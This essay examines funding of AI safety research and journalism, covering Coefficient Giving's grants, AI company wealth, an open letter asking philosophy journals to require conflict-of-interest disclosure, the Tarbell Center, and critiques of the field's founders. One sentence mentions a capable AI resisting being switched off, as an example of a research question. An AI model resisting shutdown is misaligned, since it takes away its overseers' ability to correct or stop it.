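Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor, and most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 sum was about a third of all the money it directed that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

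The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants or jobs in grantmaking, estimates what eleven funders give to AI safety. Five of them matter most here:

| Funder | Main source of its money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
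| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, and the digest counts a different set of Coefficient Giving's grants from the one in its own total. Even so, Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of what the eleven funders gave in 2025.

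Open Philanthropy was almost as dominant at some of the institutes, supplying roughly two-thirds of the main grants that Sandberg lists for FHI and half of GPI's starting funds.

For a few months in 2022 the field had a second major funder. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February, planning to give away at least $100 million that year, and collapsed with his company in November. Organisations that had counted on its money turned to Open Philanthropy, as the Center for AI Safety did for its philosophy fellowship. The Future of Life Institute was less exposed to the collapse because the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin had given it coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

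Besides choosing among applicants, Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to bring it bigger plans and helps create new ones it thinks should exist. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. A donor that works this way has a great deal of influence over which questions people study, even if it never comments on their answers.

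Employees of the donor Open Philanthropy wrote some of the field's central texts. Carlsmith, for example, was working there when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI.

### Money from the AI companies

Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. OpenAI's foundation has begun to make grants, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the expected increase in AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but nonprofits are already planning for it.

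The older donors have a stake in the industry too. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Austin Chen, the founder of the grantmaking platform Manifund, suspects that they are "pretty leveraged into AI" and asks what a crash in AI companies' value would do to safety funding (Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

So the people who pay for warnings about AI often grow richer when AI companies do well. It is less clear which way this would bias the research. Funders might prefer warnings that make AI sound impressive, or they might avoid paying for anything that could lead to a ban. Tallinn, at least, does not fit the second description. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, his priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI, most of which would probably lower the value of his shares.

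### An open letter to philosophy journals

For years medical journals have required authors to disclose such ties, but most philosophy journals have not. In the summer of 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to do the same. O'Connor told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the previous five years (quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026).

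Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* reprints the letter's main request, that authors disclose any conflict of interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. Financial conflicts include jobs, consulting, grants and investments. Non-financial ones include unpaid consulting, free access to a company's data or models, and close personal relationships with its employees. Journals would print the disclosures with the articles, collect them for articles already published, and correct or even retract a paper whose author had failed to disclose.

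*Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, by O'Connor and Callender, supports its case with a comparison to tobacco. Cigarette companies could change what the whole literature seemed to show without paying anyone to lie, by funding honest research on subjects that suited them, such as other causes of lung cancer. A social media company could do the same by funding work on how users spread misinformation, which would draw attention away from the company's own part in the problem.

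About 170 people had signed the letter when that post appeared. According to a Chinese news report, *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (Xu 许, 2026), there were soon more than 200 signatories, including Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for her work on industry-funded doubt about tobacco and climate change. The report also quotes the Cambridge philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who found it strange that philosophy didn't already have such a disclosure norm.

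*Philosophy of Science* requires authors to list all the restricted research funding they have received in the past 36 months, even if it did not pay for the paper, according to Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*. Funding is restricted if the funder limits how the money may be used.

*The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most selective journals, responded first. Someone at the journal commented on O'Connor and Callender's post that the editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions. When submissions reopened on 17 August, the journal asked authors for statements of funding and potential conflicts of interest, neither of which it had requested in its *Memo to Authors* (2024). The timing suggests that the letter prompted the change, though the editors may have already planned it.

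### Is philosophy biased towards the companies, or against them?

The philosopher Victor Kumar supports disclosure but thinks the letter addresses the wrong bias. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), he accepts that money can distort philosophy without making any single argument unsound. A funded author might ignore an awkward question, or spend pages on a weak objection and two sentences on a strong one, and readers cannot see these choices by checking the argument.

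Kumar says that the vast majority of work in AI ethics criticises AI. He cites Peter Königs, who argues that journals are far more likely to accept a paper that attacks AI than one that praises it. Grants also go to people who can describe an ethical problem in need of study. Professors also have reason to resent AI, since students now hand in essays written by chatbots. In these conditions, Kumar writes, "a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew the literature". He discloses that a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and a research consortium supported his essay.

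Callender answered in the comments that biased work can do great damage even when it is a small minority of research. Most research linking smoking to cancer had public or nonprofit funding. Only a handful of scientists led the denial of climate change, but companies and politicians used their work in congressional hearings and the press. Kumar replied that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than company money does, and in the opposite direction.

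Neither Callender nor Kumar offers a count of papers. Callender is right that a count would not settle how much influence a few papers have outside universities. Kumar's description of the incentives is plausible, but it oddly implies that academic fashion and philanthropic money both encourage papers on existential risk, because a paper arguing that AI could destroy humanity is also critical of AI. Kumar thinks company money may encourage them too. He suggests that companies fund research on extinction because it makes their technology seem "world-historically powerful", though he gives no evidence of their motives.

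The tobacco comparison also works less well for most of the money in this field. Cigarette companies paid for research that made their product look safe, whereas Coefficient Giving pays for research that makes AI look dangerous. Still, O'Connor and Callender list Open Philanthropy among the private funders whose money entered philosophy before the discipline had any rules for it, and the worry that funders influence which topics get studied applies to a charity as much as to a company.

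One organisation, the Center for AI Safety, helped to pick the subject of the *Philosophical Studies* issue on AI safety, pay some of its authors and edit the results. There is no sign that the editors favoured one conclusion, and they published sceptics too. In the same comment thread, Patrick Lin asked whether reviewers and editors should disclose their ties as well, and for this issue those ties may matter more than the authors'.

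### Objections to disclosure

Lin signed the letter but worried about how much disclosure would cover. He doubted he could work out who had sponsored every conference trip he had made in twenty years. O'Connor thought paid travel should count, and Callender recalled that drug companies used to fly doctors to the Bahamas.

Others wondered what would come after disclosure, since O'Connor and Callender had called it only a first step. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, did not object to disclosing this but asked whether journals might one day refuse to review work by people like him. Callender said that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency. This did not reassure Kumar, who argued that if AI companies were like tobacco companies, disclosure would be far too weak a response, so people who accept the comparison will probably ask for more.

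Disclosure may not reduce bias. The editors of the medical journal *PLoS Medicine* once warned that it can make bias worse and does not remove the conflict of interest (Williams, in *Dangers of Disclosure*). A more certain benefit of disclosure is that it gives researchers the data they need to test whether funding affects conclusions.

### The Tarbell Center

Some of the same donors fund news coverage of AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, calls "close to the AI safety movement". Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of public grants, records almost $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022:

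| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | 1% |

Tarbell is best known for a one-year fellowship, in which fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism and then nine months in a newsroom. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, Time and *MIT Technology Review* among past hosts. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Tarbell said it planned to increase the number of fellows from 16 to 20 in 2026 and to double its grants for individual reporting projects to $800,000. It also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that called Yudkowsky and Soares's book a wake-up call. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page for donors, says Tarbell has supported more than 50 journalists.

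In October 2026 Tarbell promised to give newsrooms and other media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that the money can pay for whole reporting teams. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR, and another NPR project received $250,000. Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's two hosts, reported the 2023 statement on extinction for the New York Times, but the grant came three years later and cannot have affected that report.

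Nonprofit newsrooms usually protect their independence by giving donors no say over individual stories. Such a rule would stop a donor from blocking an unwelcome article, but it would do little about Tarbell's main influence, which comes before anyone writes a story. Tarbell chooses the fellows, teaches them about AI, and gives some newsrooms an AI reporter they might not otherwise have hired.

### Complaints about paid-for coverage

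The harshest complaint came from Kevin Bass (2026), who wrote on the social network X in September 2026 that Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares. He says the same fortune supports both Tarbell, which in his view spreads fear of AI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He accuses them of "selling the problem, and then selling the solution" and wants Congress to investigate.

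Grant records confirm that Tarbell depends on Coefficient Giving, and readers of a Tarbell-funded story about Anthropic should know that. The rest of the accusation is weaker, because the only links Bass offers are shared donors and people who move between the organisations. He gives no example of a story that Tarbell or its donors changed, or of one that a reporter dropped because it would have hurt Anthropic.

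The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The Center also funds reporting on AI, giving nine fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate subjects such as surveillance and the building of data centres.

AI companies pay newsrooms. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the past few years, much more than Microsoft or Google, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). In September it promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme on AI in local news (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). This money mostly helps newsrooms use AI, not report on extinction. Anthropic had given no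 such funding by mid-October.

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, resists the idea that newsrooms should vet their donors. He argues that banning some donors makes people doubt that the newsroom can cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse the rest. He would have taken money from the Koch family, well-known conservative donors, had they offered it. But he urges caution about OpenAI because it has become such a large donor. His defence of taking donors' money would also apply to Tarbell's money, as would his caution, because 89% of Tarbell's recorded money comes from one source.

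Tarbell may also change less than either side thinks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to its aims, wrote in a 2025 review of charities that he was unsure whether it needed more money, because technology reporting was growing every day without it. Extinction was still a small part of AI news in the samples that end in October 2024, though Tarbell made its largest grants to newsrooms later.

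Donors who worry about AI's present harms also have money. Humanity AI, a fund shared by several foundations, announced more than $18 million in grants for work on democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education.

### The founders' beliefs

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to ideas that predate these grants. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that a group of overlapping ideologies drives both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it. They call the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say these movements share members, donors and a vision of a technological utopia, and inherit ideas about improving the human species from twentieth-century eugenics. Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, used to be a longtermist.

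Their history is partly uncontroversial, since several of the field's founders came from transhumanism. The eugenics charge is more disputed. Transhumanists generally say people should be free to choose enhancements for themselves, which is very different from states deciding who may have children. The label also groups people who want to stop AI with people who want to build it as fast as possible.

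Defenders reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. Whether a capable AI would resist being switched off does not depend on who first asked the question. Turing and Good had also warned about the danger decades before effective altruism existed.

This reply works well for arguments that people can check step by step, but less well for estimates of probability. Anyone who relies on another person's P(doom) is trusting that person's judgement, so it matters if the people making these estimates mostly share beliefs and friends. The reply also works less well for the definition of existential risk, since people who reject transhumanism have no reason to accept its account of humanity's potential.

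In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field at the time, criticised its reliance on the founders' utopian assumptions. Cremer wrote afterwards that some colleagues who read drafts had warned them that they could lose their funding for criticising leading effective altruists. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Even an unjustified fear could keep people quiet, and a study of published papers would not show what they had decided not to write.

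### How could anyone measure the influence?

Funders' effect on topic choice is the easiest to look for, because researchers can count papers before and after the money arrives. In the review by Jehn and colleagues, AI's share of the academic literature on global risks stayed fairly steady even after Open Philanthropy began making large grants to FHI in 2017. This rough test is mild evidence that donors did not pull scholars towards AI from other global risks, though they may well have helped the whole literature to grow. The count also leaves out most technical work on alignment, where much of the money goes.

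Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of philosophers with and without such funding. Researchers have made this comparison for drug trials, and found that manufacturer-funded trials more often favour the drug. For AI, Callender could cite only *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper on technology companies' funding of computer scientists, and warned that its dataset was "super small".

Simply comparing funded authors with unfunded ones would be misleading, because people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for money to study it. It would be better to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, or to follow the same authors before and after they were funded. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, some of its grantees had already received their money and others never did, largely by accident of timing. A researcher could check whether the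 two groups went on to study different things.

Citations might show whether a small community mostly reads its own members' work. Jehn and colleagues studied who writes the literature but did not sort authors by funder. Researchers could use disclosure statements to test whether authors who share a donor cite one another more often than they cite others writing on the same topic.
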